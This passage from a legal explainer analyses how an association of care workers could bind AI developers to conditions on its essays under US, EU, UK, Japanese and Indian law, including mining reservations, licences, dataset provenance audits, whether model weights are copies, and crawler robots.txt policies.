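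A digital lock helps with a refusal more than with a use limit or a values demand. It can keep a developer out, but a developer that enters with permission and later supplies a surveillance company has not circumvented the lock. The lock still helps with the latter two conditions because it makes developers accept a contract before they get access.

### Choosing a route for the essays

If the association discovers that a developer trained on its essays, its lawyer could work through these questions:

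1. Did the developer accept the terms? If so, start with contract, and check whether the broken promise goes beyond a promise not to copy.
2. Did it get past a password or another real barrier? If so, consider an anti-circumvention claim.
3. Was the training fair use? If so, the copyright claim ends here, along with any licence condition.
4. If it was not fair use, did the developer have a licence? A developer that copied outside the licence's limits infringed. One that stayed within them and broke a later duty probably only broke a promise.

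The answers depend heavily on how the association publishes.

| Condition | Essays on an open web page | Essays behind an agreement that the developer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An infringement claim if training is not fair use; robots.txt serves only as evidence | A contract claim, at serious risk of preemption in New York; also an infringement claim if training is not fair use |
| Use limit | An infringement claim if training is not fair use and the developer copied outside the licence; little protection against later misuse by customers | A good contract claim against the developer if it breaks its own duties; no contract claim against a customer that agreed to nothing |
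| Values demand | No right to a review; at most an infringement claim against a developer that trained without signing | A contract claim to the review, as far as the agreement specifies what the developer must do |

The agreement should name the company that accepts it and require that company not to share the essays. A developer that used an automated agent to click "I agree" probably could not avoid the agreement on that ground, because most American states have a law that lets electronic agents form contracts without a person reviewing each step.

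The association can refuse developers without an agreement by keeping the essays behind a login and denying developers access, though this also shuts out any family that finds the site through a search engine. The agreement would limit use much more effectively than the notice under the essays, but only if the association takes down the open copies. Otherwise, a developer can find the same text on a public page and has no reason to sign.

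## Making a condition binding in the European Union and elsewhere

In the European Union, the association can leave its essays on an open web page and still require developers to ask for permission. EU copyright law has specific exceptions rather than a general fair use rule, and the one that AI companies rely on for training does not apply when an author objects in the right form.

### The two mining exceptions

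Both exceptions come from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which member states have written into their national laws. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns and correlations. A linguist's word counts clearly fit that definition. Paul Keller, an editor of the IETF's draft vocabulary, writes in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* that EU courts have so far consistently treated using works to train AI as text and data mining too.

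Under the general exception in Article 4, anyone, including a for-profit company, may copy lawfully accessible works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not cover publication. IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) points out that Article 4 does not mention the right to make works available to the public. A developer could therefore copy the care workers' essays to train a model, but would need some other permission to publish a dataset containing them.

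Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the owner has "expressly reserved" the use of the work "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content online. Once the association has made a valid rights reservation, a developer that copies the essays in the EU to train a commercial model needs a licence, even if the training was transformative or the association lost no sales.

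Article 3 allows universities and other research organisations, as well as libraries, museums and archives, to copy and mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Owners cannot reserve their rights against this exception, and Article 7 makes contract terms that conflict with it unenforceable. A university could therefore study how nurses write about death, or train a research model on the essays, whatever conditions the association had set.

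To qualify, a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission recognised by the state. A company with decisive influence over it may not receive preferential access to the results. These limits stop a developer from setting up an institute it controls to do its copying. They do not clearly prevent a university from training a model for research and publishing the weights. A company that built a monitoring product on those weights might never copy an essay, so the association would struggle to find an act to sue over.

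### What counts as a valid reservation

Recital 18 of the directive gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of machine-readable means. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but are not rules themselves. Terms and conditions are usually in ordinary prose, and courts have disagreed about whether prose counts as machine-readable.

In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (2024), Dutch newspaper publishers sued a news-monitoring service that scanned their sites. The Amsterdam District Court did not require a particular technical standard for a reservation of rights, but held that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process it. The publishers' robots.txt files blocked several named AI crawlers, including GPTBot and CCBot, but the court did not accept this as a reservation against HowardsHome's crawler. An owner who blocks only named crawlers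 may therefore not have reserved its rights against others.

Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court was more generous in *BoligPortal v. ReData*, an October 2025 ruling in a dispute between a rental-housing site and a data company. It accepted a ban on scraping and data mining that appeared in a publicly accessible policy page. Keller reads the ruling as effectively treating anything published online as machine-readable. The ruling is weak support for authors elsewhere because it was a first-instance decision and the case went to appeal. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, warns that if the meaning of "appropriate" varies by country, the reservation will not work uniformly across the EU's internal market.

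Neither case concerned AI training. The closest case is *Kneschke v. LAION*, which concerned the image dataset that artists could search through Spawning. LAION, a German non-profit, had downloaded one of Robert Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website so that a program could check whether the caption matched the image. The agency's terms banned automated programs from the site.

The Hamburg trial court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. It also suggested, without deciding, that the agency's terms might be a valid reservation because language models can process ordinary prose. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeals court agreed that the research exception applied but rejected the suggestion about the terms, so it held that the general exception protected LAION as well. The court said a reservation is machine-readable only if software can interpret it well enough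 to exclude the work automatically. The terms also did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the ban covered it.

The court applied this test to the technology of late 2021, when LAION made its copy and few crawlers could use a capable language model. Keller, writing for Wolters Kluwer, doubts that a court would reach the same result if the same facts had arisen in 2025. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is reviewing the case.

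These rulings give the care workers reason to change their notices. Their robots.txt file refuses AI training, but does not mention text and data mining, which is the wider legal term. They should add TDMRep's machine-readable reservation and a sentence to the same effect under each essay:

> We reserve all rights to text and data mining of these essays under Article 4(3) of Directive (EU) 2019/790.

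The wider wording also covers training the dementia classifier, which the newer signals leave out, because such training is automated analysis of text. The loss to research is smaller than it looks because a university can rely on Article 3, although a freelance researcher would still have to ask for permission.

### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet decided how Article 4 applies to AI training. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, alleges that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, gave his opinion in the case on 3 November 2026.

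Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes publisher Like Company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary added a pool, with dimensions, that was not in the article. Like Company relies on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in its articles.

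Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained on the articles and did not consider training an "online use". He also said that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

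*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits that Szpunar places on this permission. The first is lawful access, which means a developer may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. If the association kept its essays behind a login, a developer that bypassed it could not use the exception, even if the association had forgotten to reserve its rights.

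The second limit is the reservation, which Szpunar says is commonly made through robots.txt. He also accepts Google-Extended. A reservation in a site's terms of service could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This fits the Hamburg court's test, applied to newer technology. Developers can still dispute reliability, because a model that can interpret one site's terms in a demonstration may make many mistakes across billions of pages. But a company that sells language models to review contracts may have trouble persuading a judge that its crawler cannot interpret "no AI training".

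Szpunar also considered the three-step test for copyright exceptions. An exception must apply only in special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the owner. He concluded that the mining exception passes, although Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. The American appeals court in *ROSS* counted a similar loss against the developer. On Szpunar's approach, an EU author's main protection is the reservation, which the care workers can make as easily as a publisher with a licensing department.

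Most of the opinion is about grounding. A chatbot can infringe the press publishers' right if it gets around a paywall or other effective barrier to fetch an article, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The facts in the article remain free to use. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open implicitly consent to this use. The care workers' essays probably aren't press publications, because that right covers journalistic writing in newspapers, magazines and similar publications. The care workers could cite the reasoning by analogy in a copyright claim, but that reasoning would not stop Gemini from telling a family, in its own words, how to calm a frightened patient.

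The opinion does not bind the Court. Cornelißen reported on 4 November that the judges had started deliberating but had set no date for a judgment, and the case was still pending in mid-November. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright professor whose work Szpunar cites, notes in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) that he stresses that nobody should draw overly broad conclusions from the opinion. If the Court follows his advice on admissibility, it will not rule on training, and what counts as a valid reservation will have to be decided in another case.

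### The AI Act and training abroad

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where copying happens governs it. If a developer copies the essays onto servers in Virginia and trains its model there, the association would ordinarily have to sue under American law, where fair use may defeat its claim. Szpunar addresses training abroad first when discussing whether EU law restricts training at all, since a European reservation would be of little use to most authors if developers could avoid it by training elsewhere.

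The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is meant to close this gap. Article 53(1)(c) requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include identifying and obeying reservations under Article 4(3), using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. The duty also applies to developers that publish their weights under an open-source licence. It has covered new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

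According to Recital 106, the duty applies wherever the training takes place. This is meant to stop a company from gaining an advantage by training in a country with weaker rules and selling the model in Europe. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity. Article 53 requires compliance with EU copyright law, which does not normally govern copying in Virginia. On a narrow reading, a developer who trains a model there has no European infringement to avoid. On a broad reading, selling the model in the EU creates a separate duty to respect reservations, even where local copyright law allows developers to ignore them. The broad reading is closer to the legislators' evident purpose, but it depends heavily on a recital.

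Only public authorities can impose the fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The care workers would receive none of this money, and the Act gives them no right to sue over a poor copyright policy. They can complain to the developer or alert the Commission, which is more likely to act on a general failure to obey reservations than on a complaint about 2,000 essays.

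Developers may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. In Measure 1.3, signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to "identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols", as quoted in slides presented at W3C (2025). According to the slides, the second promise indirectly refers to TDMRep and the IETF's work. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Code, but Meta refused.

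Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. A company that downloads an archive from Common Crawl can argue that it has done neither. Article 53 is not limited to such crawlers, so the company would still need a policy that deals with reservations in acquired data. The Code does not specify how that policy should treat a page if the site's robots.txt file changed after the crawl.

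The Commission plans to publish a list of the other protocols that developers should recognise. It opened a consultation in December 2025. In the second part of his post for Wolters Kluwer, Keller describes the aim as a set of generally agreed protocols. The matter was still undecided in September 2026. That month, in *Copyright & AI*, a blog post for the technology trade association CCIA, Wham (2026) warned the Commission against mandating ineffective opt-outs that would make AI development more expensive, and urged it to support international standards. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out approach but says it can work only with clear criteria for validity and standardised reservations.

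Authors and developers therefore share an interest in a short, definite list, though they would choose different entries. The list could help the care workers by making a TDMRep reservation very hard for a signatory to ignore. It would probably not strengthen their use limit, because the consultation covers ways to reserve rights, not terms for giving permission.

### Reserving the rights and licensing them back

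In the EU, an author can set an ethical condition in two steps. First, she reserves all mining rights, so that commercial developers need permission. Then she publishes a licence that grants it on stated terms.

A full reservation avoids two problems with the simpler option of reserving rights only against developers who allow covert monitoring. The directive does not forbid a partial reservation, but this one would probably fail the Hamburg test because a crawler cannot tell what a developer's customers will do. Keller also observes that text and data mining has a legal definition, while many narrower terms have no agreed meaning. A full reservation leaves the difficult definitions to a licence that people will read.

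The association could put this sentence after its reservation:

> You may mine these essays to train an AI model only if you accept and follow our AI licence.

The two steps rest on a mixture of settled law, opinion and inference.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| AI training counts as mining | National courts have agreed so far, and so does Szpunar; the Court of Justice has not ruled |
| A valid reservation ends the general exception for that work | Settled by the text of Article 4(3) |
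| Robots.txt can express a reservation | Supported by Szpunar and the Code; the Court of Justice has not ruled |
| Terms in ordinary prose can express one | Disputed between national courts |
| The owner can license the reserved rights | Settled as a general rule of copyright |
| An ethical term can limit that licence | Inference from rulings on software licences |
| A reservation reaches training outside the EU | Disputed |

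The inference about ethical terms has some support. In *IT Development v. Free Mobile* (2019), a software owner accused a customer of modifying its program in breach of the licence. The Court of Justice held that the owner must have the protections of the EU's rules on enforcing intellectual property, even if national law treats the claim as contractual. That helps an author who can show that a developer copied outside the licence. But copyright controls modifying a program, not listening to a patient, so the ruling does not settle whether breaching the care workers' use limit would be infringement.

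National law adds a further difficulty. German courts recognise limits on a licence as limits on the copyright permission itself only if they describe a distinct kind of use, in economic and technical terms. Hardback and paperback publishing are the usual sort of example. "Training a model that nobody will use for covert monitoring" may not qualify, since the copying is the same as for any other model. A Munich court dealt with a similar problem in 2004, when it enforced the GPL. It treated the licence's duties as a condition whose breach ended the user's rights automatically. The association could adopt this solution with one more sentence:

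> This permission ends automatically if you break paragraphs (a) to (c).

Automatic termination may not stop a developer from using a model it has already trained. Suppose a Berlin company accepts the licence, trains a model, and later learns that a hospital is using it to record patients secretly. If the company does nothing for 30 days, its permission ends. It may no longer copy the essays for its next training run, but it still has the trained model. The association could claim that the company also needs permission to keep using the model's weights, but only if the weights contain a copy of the essays. A Munich court ruling against OpenAI over song lyrics gives authors some support for arguing that they do.

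The association might still have a contract claim. Article 7 stops contracts from overriding the research exception but not the general exception, so a company can validly promise not to mine a text. The American rule that defeated Genius's claim against Google has no direct counterpart in EU law. The association must prove that the company agreed. It can argue that the company accepted the licence's terms if it needed the licence and copied the essays after finding it. The main advantage of the European route is that if the company replied that it never saw the licence, it would be admitting that it had copied reserved works without permission.

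To refuse, the association needs only the first step, and the law is fairly clear. If a company copies the essays in the EU for commercial training despite a valid reservation, no mining exception protects it. It is less clear what form the reservation must take, how the place of training matters, and how the reservation affects copies obtained elsewhere.

The use limit needs both steps. It has good prospects against a developer that copies the essays with no intention of banning covert monitoring, because neither the exception nor the licence covers that developer. The case is weaker when the misuse is further removed from the copying. The association must rely on the developer to enforce its contract with a hospital that buys the finished product, as in the United States.

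The association can use the same reservation for the values demand, together with the signed agreement it would need in the United States. The agreement should state who attends the review, what information they receive and what the developer must do with their comments. A copyright owner may generally choose whom to license and on what terms, though in rare cases competition law forces a dominant owner to grant access. A developer that trains in the EU without signing infringes copyright. If a developer signs and later cancels the review, a court would find it easier to order the promised meeting than to decide whether the model treats care ethics well enough.

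The greater obstacle is that a developer can decline the offer. Szpunar thought that publishers' power to block scraping left them in a "strong bargaining position" with chatbot companies. Schrepel disagrees, because a publisher that blocks a crawler may lose visibility in search, while the chatbot company can use another publisher's article. Szpunar was discussing grounding. For training, a separate signal reduces the risk to search visibility, but a developer can do without a publisher's text even more easily, since one association's essays are a minute share of the data. The care workers' right to refuse under EU law therefore does not give a developer a reason to accept their terms instead of leaving the essays out.

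### The United Kingdom, Japan and India

British law is stricter than EU law on commercial training. Its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research by someone with lawful access, and contracts cannot override it. A company that copies the essays in Britain to train a commercial product therefore needs a licence, even if the association has not reserved its rights. The government has shelved its opt-out proposal, and its 2026 report on copyright and AI left the existing law in place.

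The association's use limit would therefore be stronger in Britain than in the EU if the copying took place in Britain, but developers can easily copy the text elsewhere. Getty Images, which sued Stability AI in London, dropped its training claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that any training had happened in Britain.

In Japan, the association would have much less bargaining power. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act allows people to use works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, when the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. Owners cannot opt out, and the exception stops only where the use would unreasonably harm their interests. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 indicates that an author's objection alone does not meet that test. The exception may not cover a developer that gets around technical measures, including robots.txt,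 to copy material that the owner sells, or seems likely to sell, as a database for analysis. The care workers would therefore do better to prepare a dataset of their essays for sale than to reword their condition.

India may go further than Japan and stop authors from withholding their works from AI training. In December 2025 a committee set up by the government's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work to which they had lawful access. In return, developers would pay royalties at rates set by a government-appointed committee, and a central body would collect and distribute them. The plan would spare small authors the work of opting out and negotiating, and some who now get nothing would be paid.

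The Indian proposal is the worst of these systems for anyone whose aim is ethical. The care workers could not use copyright to refuse training, forbid covert monitoring or insist on a review. They would receive a royalty even from a company whose product secretly listened to patients, and could not give up the money in exchange for a say. They could still keep the essays behind a login and admit only people who agreed to their terms, because the licence would depend on lawful access. An Indian court might then have to decide whether a private agreement can forbid what the compulsory licence allows.

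## Whether a condition follows the text into datasets and model weights

The association's AI licence requires a developer to pass the ban on covert monitoring to everyone who receives the model. This works only if the developer knows that the essays come with a condition and the condition has some legal force over the finished model. Dataset builders often lose the record of such conditions, and courts disagree about whether a condition on a text extends to a model trained on it.

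### Licence labels on datasets

Developers usually learn a dataset's terms from a label on its download page. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked the labels of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. On GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70 percent of the licences were unspecified. The researchers cut that share to 30 percent by searching the papers and project pages behind each dataset, so many creators had set terms that the download page didn't list. Of the Hugging Face labels they analysed, 66 percent put the dataset in the wrong category of permitted use, often one that was too permissive.

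An accurate label can still mislead, because it gives the terms set by whoever packaged the text. According to Mahari and colleagues, most packagers seem to assume that they alone own their datasets. If a student collected the care workers' essays and labelled them with the MIT licence, she would be licensing rights she doesn't have. A developer that relied on her label could still infringe the association's copyright, but the association would have no contract claim because the developer would not have agreed to the use limit.

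In a later audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licence terms from datasets to models and into software. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, and found 136,375 software projects on GitHub that used popular models. They counted a conflict when the later licence contradicted a duty or ban in the earlier one. They also checked the same pairs of licences against a European Commission compatibility table written for ordinary software.

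| Link | Links checked | In conflict | In conflict by the EU table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% |

The large gap in the second row comes from licences written for AI models, many of which ban certain uses. The EU table has no rules for these licences. In 85 percent of the model-to-application conflicts, a model under such a licence went into an application under a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of these links kept a licence of the same kind.

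I would be wrong to read 35.5 percent as the share of developers who broke a licence.

The figure is better evidence of missing terms than of breaches, because a program that only tells a user's computer to download a model from Hugging Face may not be distributing that model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of two million models, suggests that terms also go missing when models are built on other models. It found that descendants of Google's Gemma, whose licence bans certain uses, most often switched to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which ban none.

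Even light conditions get lost. Permissive licences require little more than a copy of the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5 percent of 1,015 permissively labelled datasets lacked the licence text. Only 2.3 percent, or about 23 datasets, had both the text and the notice, and 27.59 percent of the models trained on those datasets kept the notice. Applications on GitHub did much better with their own licence documents, at 74.2 percent, so programmers do follow the practice, but it hasn't spread to datasets and models.

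All these audits cover datasets that someone packaged and labelled. The essays in Common Crawl have no label of their own to begin with.

### How processing separates a text from its terms

A builder who combines thousands of sources usually puts one licence on the whole collection. Dolma's current licence, ODC-BY, covers the collection as a database but doesn't change the copyright in each text, which a developer can easily miss. The training program then shuffles the documents and joins them into sequences of several thousand tokens, so a care worker's essay may share a sequence with a recipe and a football report. Training on each sequence slightly changes a great many weights. Afterwards nobody can identify which part of the model came from the essays and apply the use limit to that part alone.

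Deduplication can replace the terms as well as delete the notice. If a nursing forum reposts an essay under a licence that allows every use, and the builder keeps the forum's copy, the dataset records a permission that the association never gave. A careful builder could keep the addresses of all the copies and apply the strictest terms attached to any of them. Mahari and colleagues applied the strictest terms when one dataset had several licences.

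In synthetic rewriting, a model turns existing text into new training text. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, for example, has about 1.9 trillion tokens of such text, including rephrased pages and question-answer pairs, alongside 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text. Rewriting an essay means copying it first, so the association may have a claim against the company that rewrites it. A close paraphrase may also infringe. But a list of tips for calming a frightened patient contains only the essay's ideas, so a developer can train on it without the association's permission.

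The software library chardet, which detects text encodings, had a copyleft licence that required modified versions to stay under the same terms. In 2026 its maintainer used an AI model to rewrite the library and replaced that licence with a permissive one. The original author objected. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a news report in which Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition, argues that the dispute shows how AI will end software licensing.

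A developer can also train on another model's answers. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a coding model released for commercial use although its training data came from OpenAI's models under terms that prohibited this. The association's clause covers "any model trained on its output", but if a hospital clerk posts a chatbot's answers on a public forum and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger has not agreed to that clause.

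### Is a model a copy of its training text?

If the weights contain a copy of an essay, everyone who downloads the weights also copies the essay and may need the association's permission. The use limit would then apply to the company that fine-tunes the model and to a hospital that runs it on its own computers. If the weights contain no copy, the association's copyright covers the developer's dataset but not the weights. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on whether model weights contain copies.

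In London, Getty Images argued that Stability AI had imported "infringing copies" of its photographs by letting people in Britain download Stable Diffusion, which Stability had trained abroad. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy at some point. She compared the model with a computer's memory chip, which is an infringing copy while it holds the copied data. She found that training on the photographs had changed the model's weights, but that the weights had never stored the photographs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), she relied on expert evidence that the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one.

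In Munich, the music collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models, because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that this was copying whether the weights stored the words or only reflected probabilities, since a copy can be one that people perceive only with technical help. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because keeping whole lyrics goes beyond analysing them.

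The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Both courts accepted that learned patterns are not copies. The London judge also accepted that a model can memorise some of its training data, but Getty had not tried to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its photographs. Taylor Wessing therefore attributes the different outcomes mainly to what the claimants proved. It is unclear how the London judge would have treated a model that could reproduce a photograph on request.

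Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December, writing in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that reasonable lawyers might differ on the point. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. On 31 July 2026, the Munich court applied its reasoning again, to melodies in the models of the music generator Suno. The court also prohibited Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). It took jurisdiction over that training under a rule for collecting societies, and the care workers' association is not one. Suno can appeal, and the Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon, since Advocate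 General Szpunar advised it not to answer the training questions in its first case.

American judges are divided too. In 2023 Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's models as adaptations of the books they were trained on. A year later, another California judge let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their pictures. The Copyright Office takes a position close to the Munich court's, that whether weights count as copies or adaptations depends on whether they retain substantial protected expression.

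On any of these views, the association would have to show that a model memorised its essays, which is unlikely. Models mainly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' expert could not get any Llama model to reproduce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Later tests did recover most of the first Harry Potter book from one Llama model, but many websites quote that book. The association's essays may appear only once or twice, and deduplication makes repetition rarer. If the builder left the notices in, a model would be more likely to memorise the notice, which appears 2,000 times, than any of the essays.

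Even if a model had memorised an essay, that would not help a claim against a customer that uses the model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Smith held that Stability's online service would not have imported anything into Britain even if the model had been an infringing copy.

### Who owns the weights?

The developer's rights also matter, because the association relies on the developer to bind its customers. Mark Lemley, a law professor, and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer, argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that the developer may have no copyright in the model's weights to license. American copyright requires creativity by a human author, and effort or expense can't replace it. People choose the training data and the model's design, but an automatic procedure calculates the weights. The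 human choices are largely methods, which copyright doesn't protect either.

If Lemley and Henderson are right, a responsible-AI licence for weights gives permission that nobody needs. Its bans are then only contractual promises, which bind a company that clicked "I agree" but not one that got the weights from someone else, and even those promises may be preempted. Lemley and Henderson don't regret this much, because they would rather have legislation separate good uses from bad ones than leave it to companies, which also use their terms to hinder competitors and researchers.

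One reply is that a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, also works automatically, and copyright protects the result. But the programmer's expression survives in the instructions, whereas it is hard to say what expression of the engineers survives in a weight. Another reply is that choosing training data is like selecting poems for an anthology, but the anthology still contains the poems. British law provides a better argument because it has long recognised copyright in some computer-generated works without a human author, though developers would still have to show that weights are original. The EU's separate database right looks less useful because it rewards investment in obtaining existing data, and the Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating data doesn't count.

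No court has settled whether a condition attached to a text still applies to datasets and model weights made from it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the open-source community has not agreed whether, or under what conditions, its standard licences can govern weights. The care workers should assume that these licences can't. Their clause already fits that assumption because it requires an agreement with each recipient.

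### Share-alike for models

Copyleft, also called share-alike, is an obvious precedent for authors who want a condition to reach the model, but its application to training is uncertain. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) warns that strong copyleft terms on training data could arguably require a developer to release the model, the training code and any new data under compatible terms. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) argues that Creative Commons licences permit training unless another of their terms restricts it. Chandrasekhar finds it legally uncertain how share-alike duties pass from training data to a model's outputs.

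Ordinary share-alike duties apply only to adaptations, so they don't cover a model that is not legally an adaptation of its training text. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which Shanklin, Hine and colleagues proposed in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (2025), addresses this by expressly extending the duty from open-source code to generative models trained on it. The licence can attach the duty to the copying that training requires, so that a developer may copy the code into its dataset only if it agrees to release the resulting model openly.

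The care workers' clause works the same way, and both clauses fail where fair use or another exception covers the copying. If the developer does need permission, enforcing the licence does not depend on whether the weights contain a copy, at least against that first developer.

Contextual copyleft also differs from the use limit in its aim, which is to keep AI development open. A company that makes hidden bedroom monitors could use the open model like anyone else. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that open models are easier to misuse and need complementary regulation.

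### Two texts with incompatible conditions

Suppose a second association publishes 6,000 diaries by relatives of people with dementia. Its licence permits training on one condition:

> If you give others the model or access to it, you must publish its weights under an open-source licence.

A developer wants to train one model on the essays and the diaries. Jewitt and colleagues treat two licences as incompatible if one requires what the other prohibits, as happens here. The diaries' licence is open-source, so it requires the developer to allow every use, including covert monitoring, which the essays' licence requires the developer to forbid.

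| What the developer does | Essays | Diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights under an open-source licence | Breach | Complies |
| Publishes the weights with the ban | Breach of neither duty to ban nor to pass on | Breach |
| Sells access with the ban and keeps the weights | Complies | Breach |
| Uses the model only in-house, for other purposes | Complies | Complies |
| Trains a separate model on each text | Complies | Complies |

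No general rule gives priority to the older or stricter licence. Each owner has given a separate permission, so the developer must satisfy both licences or leave out one of the texts. For software, version 3 of the GPL explicitly bars anyone who can't meet its terms together with their other obligations from distributing the program.

Training separate models resolves the conflict, but it is expensive, and the developer loses whatever a single model would have learned from both texts. The developer must also keep the models apart, because training the diaries' model on answers from the essays' model would extend the association's ban to the diaries' model and recreate the conflict.

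A developer can easily leave out one corpus before training, but it can't remove the diaries from the weights afterwards. Mahari and colleagues describe training as "both expensive and largely irreversible". Changing the model's licence sometimes resolves a conflict. A tool that Jewitt and colleagues built found a compatible licence for 78 percent of the dataset-to-model conflicts in their audit, but it would find none for the essays and the diaries.

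Two share-alike licences can clash even when their authors want the same thing, because each requires adapted works to carry its own terms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists the GPL followed by the European Union's open-source licence as an unresolved conflict of this kind, and notes that how such rules apply to AI models is unsettled. Two use limits rarely clash, since a developer can forbid, for example, both covert monitoring and automated denial of insurance. Demands about a model's values fall in between. A developer can hold a yearly review with each association, but no model could satisfy both if the care workers could insist that it put a patient's freedom first and the relatives could insist that it put safety first.

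The two associations could solve their problem by agreeing on an exception to the diaries' licence that allows any ban another training text requires, as long as the weights are public. The relatives would have to want this, though, and they may believe that any exception will let companies close the model again. Without an agreement, a developer will probably decide how to release the model first, then drop every text whose terms don't fit. The developer would need to check each licence only once, and neither association would take part in the decision.

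## What developers do when they meet a condition

A developer can respond to a condition on a text by leaving the text out, obeying part of the condition, ignoring it, buying permission on other terms, or using its own contract to get the author's permission.

### What the companies promise

The IAB, a committee that oversees the internet's technical architecture, reported after a workshop in September 2024 that AI crawlers differ considerably in how they treat robots.txt. The main developers now let sites use that file to refuse training, but most make an exception when a user asks a chatbot about a page.

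| Company | Collecting text for training | Fetching a page for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sites can block ClaudeBot | Claude-User also obeys robots.txt |
| OpenAI | Sites can block GPTBot | ChatGPT-User may ignore robots.txt |
| Google | Sites can refuse through Google-Extended | Generally ignores robots.txt |
| Meta | Sites can block meta-externalagent | meta-externalfetcher may ignore robots.txt |
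| Perplexity | Says its crawler doesn't collect text to train foundation models | Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt |

The companies that make the exception reason that a program fetching one page for one person is like a browser. OpenAI seems to have changed its position. In early 2025, researchers at Duke University listed ChatGPT-User among the bots that promised to respect robots.txt. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that, by August 2026, new data showed the bot reaching sites that had disallowed it, and OpenAI explained in its documentation why robots.txt might not stop it.

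The training promises are less explicit about text that a company already has. According to Anthropic's help page, blocking ClaudeBot signals that a site's "future materials" should stay out of Anthropic's training datasets. If the care workers add a refusal next year, this statement doesn't oblige Anthropic to delete essays it copied this year. A new refusal through Google-Extended may cover older copies, because it applies to all future training of Gemini.

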